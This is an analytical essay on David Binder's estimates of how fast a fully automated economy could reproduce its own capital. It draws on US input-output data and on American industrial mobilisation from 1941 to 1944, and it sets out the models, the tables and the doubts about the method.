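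All the steel goes into machines, so s = 2m. The number of machines in use is m + 0.5s, which comes to 2m. Each year's new machines must replace the tenth that wears out and also enlarge the stock at rate g:

m = (0.1 + g)·2m, so g = 0.4.

The economy doubles in 1.7 years. If it starts with 200 machines, half in workshops and half in steelworks, it makes 200 tonnes of steel and 100 machines in a year (ignoring growth during the year). Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and the other 80 are additions. With 150 machines in workshops and 50 in steelworks, it would make only 100 tonnes of steel, enough for 50 machines, so an economy with the wrong mix of industries grows slowly at first.

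The example also shows how one industry's accounts can mislead. Suppose a tonne of steel sells for a tenth of the price of a machine. After paying for steel, a workshop adds value worth 0.8 machines a year for each machine it owns, so its payback time is 1.25 years. A steelworks needs half a machine of capital for each tonne it makes per year and earns a tenth of a machine from that tonne, so its payback time is five years. The payback time for the whole economy is two years, because two machines in use produce one machine a year. Both industries would show two years only if a tonne of steel sold for a quarter of the price of a machine. Real prices reflect current wages and the returns investors currently accept, so the manufacturing ratio has the same problem.

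### The American figures

Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, applies the equation to official US data for 2017. The table of purchases covers 398 industries. (The figure of 402 in Binder's later essay is probably the count before he dropped industries without a matching commodity.) The BEA reports capital stocks for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives each industry its group's ratio of capital to output. Lists of around 60 asset types, from trucks to warehouses, show what the capital consists of. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because private firms could not operate without them, which brings the total stock to about $34 trillion.

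*Part 1* replaces workers by adding two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A firm must own about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies for every dollar a year it used to pay for physical work, because Binder's robot costs $30,000 and would replace about four people who cost $70,000 a year each. Physical and mental work both also need computing, which takes about 5 cents' worth of data-centre capital per dollar of annual wages. Binder has no data on mass production of robots, so he assumes that a robot maker buys a mix of the inputs used by makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, and needs the same kind of plant as a car maker.

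Suppose every machine in the machine-and-steel economy needs a robot that takes a tenth as much to make as the machine. The capital needed to produce one machine a year then rises from 2 to 2.2, and the growth rate falls only from 0.40 to 0.35. If the robot takes as much to make as the machine, the growth rate falls to 0.15.

The calculation for the real economy has the same pattern. Its results also depend on utilization, the share of a plant's potential output that it actually produces. Binder takes this mostly from a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers. "Full production" means that no machine stands idle during the shifts a plant already runs. "Emergency" means round-the-clock shifts, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. In the highest case, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table gives yearly growth rates, with doubling times in brackets.

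| Utilization | Free labour | Robots and computing at Binder's central cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

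Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than human crews, and engineers could design plants to run continuously. The emergency row seems the safer guide, because furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. Even that row depends on manufacturers' estimates of what they could produce in conditions few have experienced. The table also leaves out the extra wear on machines from harder use. *Part 1* estimates that this wear would take only 2.5 percentage points off the emergency rate if it rose in proportion to output.

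Robots and computing matter so little at the central cost because a fast-growing economy would put most of its effort into buildings, machine tools and metal, whatever the design of its robots. Construction would account for 19.5 percent of its output, compared with 4.7 percent today, and machinery for 17.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent. Making robots would take 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

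These rates leave out several things that would slow growth. Construction lags and more expensive mining and energy would lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.59, and any consumption would lower it further.

Results for other rich countries are similar. *Part 1* repeats the free-labour calculation at current utilization for 18 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), using a coarser table of 45 industries. Ireland and the United Kingdom have much higher growth rates than the rest, but Binder discards both because of data problems. The other 16 average 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. The rate for the United States is also 0.54 with this table but 0.61 with the detailed one, so the figures for other countries may be slightly low too.

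The spread among the 16 countries, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, is less reassuring. The two use much the same machines, and one would expect Germany's large machine-building industry to give it a high rate. Differences in how statistical offices value old capital may explain part of the gap. If so, a single country's figure could easily be off by a quarter or more. Replying to a reader, Binder reported finding no reliable data for China, which makes more machinery than any of the 18. Binder expected a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less capital.

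### Methods chosen for cheap labour

The figures so far assume that industries keep the methods they used in 2017, when labour was expensive and growth was slow. With cheap robots and rapid growth, firms would choose different methods. In the machine-and-steel economy, if a steelworks needed a quarter of a machine per tonne instead of half, the growth rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.57. *Part 3* estimates how much firms could raise the growth rate by switching to methods that exist now or once existed. It starts from a rate of 0.68, which already accounts for emergency shifts, the cost of robots and computing, and construction times close to the fastest achieved so far.

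The easiest saving is on things that firms buy only because they employ people. A mining company may provide lunches, rent offices, run a payroll department and buy trucks with cabs for the drivers. Binder went through the tables row by row and removed such purchases. He also cut the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings by 10 percent, since they would no longer need features such as dashboards and locker rooms. These cuts raise the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, and offices are the largest part of the saving. He is more confident about these cuts than about any of his other changes. That seems right, although he admits that the share he removes for lawyers, accountants and consultants is a crude estimate.

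Better management adds less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close a third of this gap by improving management, research, information technology and workers' skills. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement errors. He assumes half of the improvement would save labour, which hardly matters when labour is cheap. The other half would save roughly 6 percent on materials and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 2 to 4 for superhuman direction is far larger, so leaving it out of the human-level case makes a big difference.

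Fast growth also makes durable equipment a worse investment. If the economy doubles every year, a machine's output next year is worth half as much, relative to the economy, as its output this year. A machine that lasts three years then provides seven-eighths of the value of one that lasts forever, so it is the better buy if it costs a fifth less. Binder also discussed the case for cheap, disposable infrastructure with Moorhouse.

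Estimates of how much engineers could cut the cost of each kind of building or machine are mostly guesswork. For his upper estimate, Binder had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judge how much room there was to redesign the main parts of each capital good. He acknowledges that no measurements support these judgements. The redesigns alone would raise the rate from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from cheaper structures.

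The last change is to use more labour and less equipment for the same job. Binder puts the cost of robots and computing at about 8 percent of the wage they replace. How firms respond depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily they can replace capital with labour. The cheapest ratio of capital to labour is proportional to the relative price of labour raised to the power σ. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of labour falls to 8 percent of its old level, the ratio falls to 0.08^0.5, or 28 percent of what it was. If σ is zero, firms can't substitute and the ratio stays the same. In Binder's central case, half of all industries more than halve the equipment they need per unit of output. But economists estimated σ from small changes in wages, and nobody knows whether it would stay the same through such a large fall. Binder warns against taking these results too seriously.

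All four changes together give a rate of 1.28, or 1.41 with Claude's estimates for redesigned equipment. The economy would then double in about six months. Two-thirds of the increase from 0.68 to 1.28 comes from the three less certain changes.

Binder also tried a more empirical approach, using old American input-output tables. Calculated from these tables, the country's self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, firms replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. With cheap robots, some of the older methods would be worth using again. Binder found 97 industries whose products were similar enough to compare across decades, and used a computer to choose the best method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017.

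Binder is most confident about goods he can compare in physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. If the computer can choose old methods only for these goods, and the economy also drops what exists for human staff, the growth rate is 1.12 a year. Allowing old methods in all 97 industries, along with better management and less durable equipment, raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

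There are several reasons to doubt the historical result. An industry in 1947 may have needed less capital partly because it used richer ores or had no pollution controls to install, and reviving its methods would not restore the ores. Binder also scales up every year's output by the spare capacity plants had in 2017, which counts some output twice if factories were busier in 1947. Binder uses 1963 figures for the mix of capital in 1947. On the other hand, the calculation ties each old method to all the others from its year, so an aluminium smelter using 1972 methods must also buy legal services produced by 1972 methods. This makes the old methods look worse than they need to. The lower end of Binder's range seems much better supported than the upper end.

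Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the restriction to known methods and looks for physical limits, starting with energy. A power system can't grow faster than it replaces the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it replaces that energy in ten days, so an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 0.1 a day. Today's panels take about a year. Commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's essay debated whether this limits how fast robots could double, and one pointed out that no law of physics requires a year, since plants such as duckweed can double in a day or two. Binder reaches a similar conclusion by sketching a flimsy solar power system that would replace its energy in about ten days, but it assumes decades of engineering progress, so it has little bearing on the first doublings. With present methods, energy limits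 growth more than any other industry does. Even so, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, not counting construction delays, because making machine tools and steel also takes time.

### Doubts about the method

The series consists of blog posts that no journal has reviewed. Most of the method is in the appendices, which Binder wrote with heavy help from Claude and describes as less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing figures in *Part 1*, which moderately lowered its growth rates. The basic equation is old and well understood, so any serious mistake is more likely to be in the data.

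Leontief's successful steel forecast only partly supports this way of estimating the self-reproduction rate. His forecast required data on what industries buy from one another, which corresponds to table A. The self-reproduction rate depends just as much on table B, the capital needed per dollar of output, which a steel forecast doesn't test.

Table B may also understate the cost of equipment, because *Part 1* uses net capital stocks, which count used machines at their depreciated value. A press halfway through its life might count as half the price of a new one but still stamp as many parts. An owner who wants to double output has to buy presses at full price, and in a fast-growing economy nearly all equipment is new. If the average machine is worth two-thirds of its price when new but works just as well, growth would be up to a third slower than Binder calculates, which would lower the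 emergency rate from 0.79 to about 0.53. The actual error is probably smaller, because old machines break down more often and a newer stock needs fewer replacements.

The data describe the average plant, but growth depends on the next plant built. A new plant can use the latest design, which would make growth faster than the average suggests. It may also have to use a worse site or a poorer ore deposit, which would slow growth. Binder accounts for some of this by assuming a higher cost of mining, but he has no comparable data on new factories.

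Measuring goods in dollars does not affect the calculated growth rate, but grouping very different goods into one industry can. In the machine-and-steel economy, counting steel in kilograms instead of tonnes would leave the growth rate at 0.4. Changing a good's price likewise alters the entries in the tables but not the rate. The 2017 tables, for example, group precious-metal mining with iron mining. Such grouping can make growth look slower, because it mixes quick-growing products with slow ones. That may be why American free-labour growth is 0.61 with 398 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.54 with 45. Grouping can also hide a bottleneck, because the calculation treats all products in a group as interchangeable.

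Advanced computer chips are the most likely hidden bottleneck. A commenter on *Part 1* argued that chip production might be very hard to double every year with current technology, however much investors spent, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. djbinder replied that chips are a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by expanding more. He added that he hadn't looked into the question in detail and could have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader thought that the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, would be hard to produce in larger numbers, but that older kinds of chips would be much easier.

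The disagreement is partly about whether difficulty in making chips can be represented as a higher price. In Binder's model, the economy would still double in about two years even if chips became ten times as expensive. But if nobody could make enough chips at any price, the cost figures would be irrelevant until someone learned how. The outcome also depends on how much computing robots need, since an economy that could control them with older chips would avoid the shortage.

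A similar difficulty is that American firms may not know how to make everything the country imports. Binder assumes a closed economy, which in effect lets American firms produce these imports at the average cost of the American industry that makes similar goods. This is reasonable for steel, but it may not be for a machine tool that only one or two foreign firms know how to make, because the table of purchases doesn't show whether an American firm could make one at all. This objection is stronger for one country alone than for a group of industrial countries that share their technology.

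The best independent check, though also the crudest, comes from an engineer who commented on the series. He had estimated how long a machine shop with human staff would take to make a copy of itself, and also got about a year. He looked at particular machines instead of industry totals, which avoids most of the problems with the tables but covers only a small part of what an economy needs. He then proposed building everything at a fifth of its normal size, which would make many industrial processes run about five times as fast, and got a doubling time of five weeks. He acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way. A miniature economy would also still have to build full-sized goods eventually.

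## How long today's economy would take to change over

Today's economy can't grow at the self-reproduction rate until its industries are in the right proportions. The United States would have to raise machinery from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent and electronics from 1.1 to 6.4 percent, according to Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. These shares are only a rough guide because they use today's prices, which would change. They imply that machinery would have to go through about four more doublings than the economy as a whole.

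The machine-and-steel economy shows how quickly the mix can change. If 150 of its 200 machines are in workshops and 50 are in steelworks, it has enough steel for only 50 new machines, so the owners put all of them into steelworks. After losses to wear, the economy has 230 machines, 15 percent more than before. The next year it has steel for 95 new machines and grows by 31 percent. The owners can then divide the machines equally between the two industries, and growth reaches its maximum of 40 percent in the third year.

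### A new sector inside the old economy

Binder's simplest model of the change has only two parts. Investors set up an automated sector with capital K, which reinvests everything it makes and so grows at rate g. The old economy has a constant yearly output Y and supplies the new sector with a fraction s of it. Then

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y,

and if the sector starts with nothing,

K = (s·Y/g)·(e^(gt) − 1).

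Let k be the ratio of capital to yearly output. The new sector produces as much as the old economy once K reaches k·Y, so total output has doubled after

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·k/s) years.

Private investment is about 18 percent of American GDP, and about 13 percent of GDP goes into physical capital, including housing. Binder takes 13 percent as a rough upper limit on s, because consumer goods and services would be of no use to the new sector. He finds that output would double in about five years at that limit and in about twelve if s were only 0.1 percent. The formula gives similar results if k is 3 and g is 0.6:

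| Share of output diverted (s) | Years to double if g is 0.6 | Years to double if g is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

Cutting s from 13 to 0.1 percent makes the new sector 130 times smaller at every date. That is about seven doublings, and at a growth rate of 0.6 per year each doubling takes 1.2 years, so the changeover takes about eight years longer. A slower growth rate lengthens every doubling. In this model, investors' caution therefore affects the length of the changeover less than a mistake in the self-reproduction rate does.

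Two of the assumptions are questionable, but correcting them makes little difference. The ratio of 3 reflects today's economy, including its houses and offices. A sector that adds 60 percent to its capital each year needs capital worth only 1.7 years of the old economy's output to match that output. On the other hand, investors could not divert the full 13 percent without shrinking the old economy, because some of that spending replaces worn-out capital. If half of the 13 percent must go to replacement and k is 1.7, output doubles in 4.7 years.

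A more serious problem is that the new sector can't turn a dollar of today's investment into a dollar of whatever it needs. Much of that investment is in houses and other buildings, and builders can't supply machine tools. Answering this objection requires a model with separate industries.

### Seventy-one industries and a planner

Binder also modelled the change with 71 American industries, using the 2017 tables. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible at the end of the period, in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows, and new capital can come only from the output left after industries have replaced worn-out equipment and met their own needs and those of consumers.

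Binder holds consumption at its present level so that the build-out makes nobody poorer. He also holds net exports and production methods fixed. All additional machinery therefore has to come from American factories. A country that starts with more heavy industry, such as China, would have less to change.

The choice of goal hardly matters if the goal is distant, because of the turnpike theorem, which Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. A driver on a long trip does best to take the motorway for most of the way, even if it isn't on the direct route. In the same way, a planner who wants as much electricity as possible fifteen years from now should first build the mix of industries that grows fastest, expand it, and switch to power stations near the end. A planner who wants shoes should do the same for most of the period. Someone who needs results in two years may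 do better to start making the desired product immediately.

In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months because they start very small and the planner diverts resources to them. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are the slowest of the important industries because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder counts the whole economy as doubled when utilities have doubled. The table shows how many years each doubling of utilities takes if new capital can be used immediately. The last column gives the doubling time once the economy has the right mix.

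| Scenario | First doubling | Second | Third | At the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current utilization | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, current utilization | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Same costs, round-the-clock operation | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The first doubling takes two to three times as long as the third, when the change of mix is nearly complete. Anyone projecting from the first two years of growth would therefore underestimate how fast the economy was about to grow.

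Round-the-clock operation saves almost two years, partly because existing plants produce more before new ones are built. But it requires night crews from the start, when there are hardly any robots. People could fill some of these shifts, since Binder expects the boom to draw more human workers into factories at first, and AI direction of the kind Davidson and Hadshar describe would make them more useful. Still, an economy could hardly switch every plant to continuous operation on the first day, so 2.4 years looks too short even before allowing for construction.

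In a 2026 essay, Binder says that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. Two sets of assumptions give roughly these figures. The first is current utilization with no construction lags. The second is round-the-clock operation with an average lag of half a year and half of all output reinvested, which gives 4.3 years and then 2.3. Binder does not report a result for current utilization with the same lag and reinvestment rate. The lag and lower reinvestment add 1.9 years to the first doubling under round-the-clock operation. If they added the same under current utilization, the first doubling would take a little over six years.

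Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves little time in the model. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, and Binder lets the planner demolish some of them and reuse the parts. Even if the planner could recover every component at full value, this would save at most a few months. Most of the capital is used to make things people want, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Letting households put off buying durable goods also makes a negligible difference.

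The model's assumptions about switching products within an industry are much more optimistic. It treats machinery as a single industry that includes farm tractors, air-conditioning equipment and machine tools, so the planner can in effect switch a tractor plant to making machine tools instantly and at no cost. Real plants need new tooling, and their suppliers need new orders and designs. The 398-industry table would separate more of these products, but Binder found it too slow to solve for the best path. A bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry, a risk Binder acknowledged for computer chips, is therefore a greater risk here than in the calculation of the maximum growth rate.

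### How much people would save

Holding consumption at its present level while the economy grows several times larger requires the savings rate to rise above 60 percent by the second year and to nearly 90 percent by the fourth. Binder agrees that no real economy would hold consumption flat for that long.

The Ramsey rule, a standard result in economics, gives the growth rate that best balances consumption now against more consumption later:

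x = (g − ρ)/η.

Here x is the growth rate of consumption and of the whole economy, g is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Capital saved today grows at rate g, while the value of the consumption it will provide falls at rate ρ because it comes later and at rate η·x because people will be richer. Saving more stops being worthwhile when ρ + η·x equals g.

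Suppose g is 0.59, the figure from Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that allows for construction lags and more expensive mining and energy. If ρ is 0.1 and η is 1.5, the economy grows at 0.33 a year and doubles in 2.1 years, with about 55 percent of output reinvested. The doubling time is 1.4 years if η is 1, the most common answer in Drupp and colleagues' (2018) survey of more than 200 economists, and 2.8 years if η is 2. The discount rate, ρ, is higher if people fear that war or another catastrophe will destroy their investments, because they then have less reason to save. Raising ρ to 0.3 while η stays at 1.5 lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 years.

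Binder's essay gives a shorter doubling time, 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies doubling every ten months if everything is reinvested, which is about right only if there are no construction lags and resource costs don't rise. With g at 0.59, an economy that reinvests half its output would double about every 28 months.

These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix. To estimate how long the change would take, Binder capped the share of output that could be invested. He did not try to solve the full Ramsey problem, because he sees no good reason to trust any one theory of saving in such unusual conditions. With round-the-clock operation and no lags, utilities double in 2.6 years at a 50 percent cap, 3.8 years at 30 percent, and just under six years at 20 percent. The last case is closest to the United States today, which consumes about four-fifths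 of its output. Raising the cap above about 70 percent doesn't help, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand fast enough to use the extra savings.

He also tried letting consumption grow at a steady rate after a one-year wait. The wait is necessary because several industries now sell their whole surplus to consumers, which leaves nothing for expansion. Even when consumption grows quite fast, utilities double in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. At savings rates of 60 to 80 percent, people consume less at first but overtake the low-saving cases within a few years.

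Competition could push saving well above what people would choose on their own. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years. A government that saw a rival pulling ahead like this would be under great pressure to respond, and firms would face similar pressure to protect their market share. Binder therefore expects a military build-up or a race between powers to drive savings rates very high. But output that goes into weapons slows the growth of capital just as consumption does, because weapons don't make more factories. An arms race would speed up industrial expansion only if governments put factories before weapons, and a government that expected war soon might not.

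### Markets instead of a planner

Binder's planner knows what every industry will need for years ahead and never builds the wrong plant, whereas investors would have to guess, and would bid against each other for the same machine tools and construction crews. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the early years, even though automation would eventually make them very cheap. High prices would partly replace the planner by bringing idle factories back into use and showing investors what was scarce. But an investor who orders a plant based on today's prices won't sell its output until a year or two later, when dozens of rivals may have opened plants too, creating a glut that a planner would have foreseen.

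Rising prices and interest rates could also hurt households. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* feared that wages would fall while energy and materials became more expensive, and that people who had lost good jobs could not refinance their debts. The model excludes this by assuming that everyone's present consumption is maintained. In a market, some people would probably consume less. That would free resources for investment and speed up the build-out, unless widespread defaults or a political reaction interrupted it.

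Investors might not start the boom. Caballero (2026) models an economy that could settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. Rational pricing alone does not move this economy from the low level to the high one. That takes a period of optimism, in which investors expect high returns, share prices and interest rates rise, and investment accelerates. If enough AI capital is built, the economy stays at the high level even after share prices fall back. This is a good reason not to assume that markets would follow the planner's path. But the need for optimism may matter less under full automation, because a factory that could pay for itself in two years would attract investment without unusual optimism.

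Binder accepts that investors might hesitate before redirecting capital, and that early automated construction might be slow while builders learned. But he thinks the economy will probably have shifted towards automation and capital goods before AI reaches human level, which would shorten the change. He leaves both effects out because he sees no reliable way to estimate them. In the essay he adds that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer about the date of the explosion but a weaker one for premise 3, since three years of hesitation would nearly double a four-year estimate.

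The two-part model gives a rough idea of how much mistaken investment would delay growth. If a third of all new capital were useless, both g and s would fall by a third. The ratio g/s would stay the same, so the time to double would rise by half, from 4.5 years to 6.7. The first doubling would take twenty years only if more than three-quarters of new capital were useless.

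## What United States industry did from 1941 to 1944

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States government changed the country's mix of industries, as Binder's planner does on paper. The government rationed metals, stopped civilian car production and turned much of heavy industry over to weapons. The results are good evidence about how fast an industrial economy can change what it makes, but weaker evidence about how fast factories can build more factories, because most of the extra output was weapons.

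### The four years in figures

The industrial production figures in the table come from the OECD's *Production, Sales, Work Started and Orders*, rescaled so that 1941 is 100. The other figures come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), the yearly report of the War Production Board, which directed the effort. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real national product (1939 prices) | $111 | $121 | $132 | $135 |
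| War share of that | $10 | $36 | $53 | $54 |
| Consumer spending (1939 prices) | $69.7 | $67.0 | $66.6 | $68.3 |
| Industrial production (1941 = 100) | 100 | 115 | 139 | 150 |
| Munitions (August 1943 costs) | $8.5 | $31.6 | $56.4 | $61.3 |
| Expansion of plant and other facilities | $16.7 | $21.8 | $15.0 | $9.3 |
| Steel ingots (million short tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Aluminium ingots (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
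| Unemployed (millions) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Armed forces (millions) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Workers in manufacturing, mining and construction (millions) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 18.1 |

Munitions output rose 7.2-fold in three years, doubling every 13 months on average, but growth slowed quickly. Output would double in about six months at the growth rate between 1941 and 1942, in 14 months at the following year's rate, and in eight years at the 1944 rate. Part of this slowdown was deliberate. The armed forces cut their 1944 program from $68.8 billion in January to $62.1 billion in December, partly because they were losing fewer aircraft than expected. Still, converting existing factories to munitions would produce a burst that levels off within three years. Factories that built more factories could have kept up the pace for longer.

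The economy as a whole grew much more slowly. Real national product rose 22 percent, which implies a doubling time of more than ten years. War output grew by $44 billion in 1939 prices. About $24 billion of that came from higher total output, and $20 billion came from producing less of everything else.

Consumer spending fell by only 4 percent between 1941 and 1943 and then began to recover, although spending on durable goods such as cars fell by more than half. In another series, cited in Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025), consumption was higher in every year of the war than in 1940. Non-war output fell by $22 billion between 1941 and 1943. Consumer spending accounts for only $3 billion of that drop, so most of the rest must have been private investment and civilian government spending. An economy that prioritized growth would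 protect investment instead.

The output figures depend on how one values weapons. Wartime statisticians lacked the data for a price index and assumed that munitions prices were flat, according to Alexander Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025). An index that the government developed decades later shows that those prices fell, so estimates that use it show faster real growth. But even at twice the growth rate in the table, the economy would have needed more than five years to double.

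Industrial production rose by half in three years, a rate that would double output in about five years. The exact growth is uncertain because, as Field points out, by 1944 more than half of the Federal Reserve's index, the best-known American series, was estimated from hours worked, adjusted upward using optimistic guesses about productivity.

Steel output, which is easier to count, rose by only 8 percent. The country already made enough steel for a world war and diverted it from civilian uses. Some smaller materials industries grew very fast. Aluminium output nearly tripled in two years, and synthetic rubber output rose from 8,400 long tons in 1941 to 753,000 in 1944.

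### Where the capacity came from

The Depression partly explains the expansion, because companies could at first increase output by reopening plants and rehiring people. Industrial production was 18 percent lower in 1938 than in 1929, and 10.9 percent of American workers were still unemployed in May 1940, when Germany invaded France. Most of this slack was gone by the time the United States entered the war. Ethan Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the economy as close to full employment by late 1941, although an average of five million people were unemployed that year.

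After 1941, most of the additional workers replaced people who had left for the armed forces. The labour force, including the armed forces, grew by 8.3 million between 1941 and 1944 as women and young people took jobs, and unemployment fell by 4.2 million. But the armed forces grew by 9.8 million, so civilian employment rose by less than 3 million. Longer hours also increased the labour supply. The average working week in manufacturing was 40.6 hours in 1941, so a return to the 1929 average of 44.2 hours would by itself have added 9 percent.

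Foreign governments had already started the expansion of the American aircraft industry. By 1940, Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 American planes and put $72 million into the factories that would build them, according to Brian Potter's *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years* (Construction Physics, 2024). By one estimate, this investment brought the later build-up forward by a year. American companies had still finished only one in twelve of their wartime planes by the time of Pearl Harbor, out of roughly 300,000 built between 1940 and the end of the war.

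Conversion was fastest in the car industry. American companies made about three million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war, according to the U.S. Department of War. They went on to make trucks, tanks, guns and about 56 percent of the war's 800,000 aircraft engines. But Ford's existing equipment could supply only a tenth of the tooling for an aircraft engine designed by Pratt & Whitney, and Ford had to build the rest. The car companies mostly contributed buildings, managers, trained workers and suppliers. They also lost output while they retooled. Rockoff repeats Field's peacetime example of Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A, which cut its production from 1.55 million cars in 1926 to 400,000 in 1927.

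The government paid for most of the new war plants. It supplied 31 percent of all spending on facilities in 1941 and 64 percent in both 1942 and 1943. Aircraft makers could not finance expansion on this scale, and banks were reluctant to lend for plants that might have no customers after the war. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency, therefore built factories and leased them to companies. By the end of the war, the government owned about 90 percent of the country's capacity to make aircraft.

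The War Production Board also decided who got materials. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, it gave each military and civilian agency a quarterly quota of steel, copper and aluminium. In 1944 the military received 78 percent of the aluminium, 75 percent of the alloy steel and 55 percent of the ordinary carbon steel. The Board could also requisition goods, schedule deliveries of parts and order mills to switch particular looms to different fabrics.

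Even with these powers, the government faced problems that Binder's planner does not. Factories and machine tools ran short first. Once new machine tools were in place, they could use more metal than the mills produced, and when metal supplies improved, plants ran short of bearings, valves and small motors. By 1944 the main shortage was labour. During the first 20 months after Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board found that more items were behind schedule than on schedule. Manufacturers hoarded materials, and in 1942 and 1943 officials deliberately set unrealistically high aircraft schedules to push builders to produce more and to secure enough supplies.

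Machine tools make the parts of other machine tools, which brings them closer to self-reproduction than any other wartime product. They were almost the only goods rationed before Pearl Harbor. Potter writes that yearly output rose by a factor of 50, but he gives no starting year, and a starting point deep in the Depression would explain much of the rise. The expansion was brief. In July 1944, the Board let toolmakers accept ordinary civilian orders again, a sign that the main shortage was over.

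### Aircraft

In 1937 the American aircraft industry produced about 3,100 planes, most of them small private ones. Its output before the war was worth a quarter as much as the country's production of cans. In May 1940 President Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year, which many people thought fantastic. The industry delivered 46,907 aircraft in 1942, 84,853 in 1943 and 96,270 in 1944. (The War Production Board's count for 1944 is 96,359.)

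Total weight is a better measure of aircraft production than the number of aircraft because bombers replaced trainers and light fighters. By Potter's figures, the total weight of aircraft produced each year rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months. The Board's figures give the same pace over a shorter period. Plants made 95 million pounds of airframes in the 18 months to December 1941 and ten times as much in 1944. The yearly rate therefore rose 15-fold in the three and a quarter years between the midpoints of those periods, which is also a doubling every ten months.

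According to Potter, total manufacturing output tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling every 3.2 years on average. The OECD index, which also covers mining and utilities, rose 2.5-fold over the same period, doubling every 3.8 years. Both rates overstate the underlying growth because they start from a slump year. Measured from 1937, before the slump, the OECD index took six years to double.

| Output | Period | Average doubling time |
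|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, by weight | 1939–1944 | 10 months |
| Munitions | 1941–1944 | 13 months |
| Manufacturing | 1938–1943 | 3.2 years |
| Industrial production | 1937–1943 | 6 years |
| Real national product | 1941–1944 | More than 10 years |

The fastest-growing sectors were the ones that started small, because a large economy could supply them. Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 three years later, a doubling every nine months. The floor space of aircraft engine factories grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet during the war. The aircraft industry therefore added a great deal of new capital and did not rely only on converted car plants, but its aluminium, concrete, machine tools and workers came from elsewhere in the economy.

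Adding workers contributed more to the growth in production than better methods did. The office that scheduled aircraft production calculated that a worker made 1.05 pounds of airframe a day in July 1941 and 2.70 pounds in July 1944. If output per worker rose 2.6-fold while production rose 15-fold, the amount of labour must have grown nearly sixfold.

The speed-up also took years of preparation. Most American wartime aircraft needed two to three years from the start of design to the fifth finished plane, and nearly all took more than another year to reach the five-hundredth. Before June 1940, engineers had already begun designing almost every model that the country mass-produced during the war. Production also required more than money. While Congress debated profit limits and tax rules in the summer of 1940, the government ordered just 343 planes in the 100 days after Roosevelt's request.

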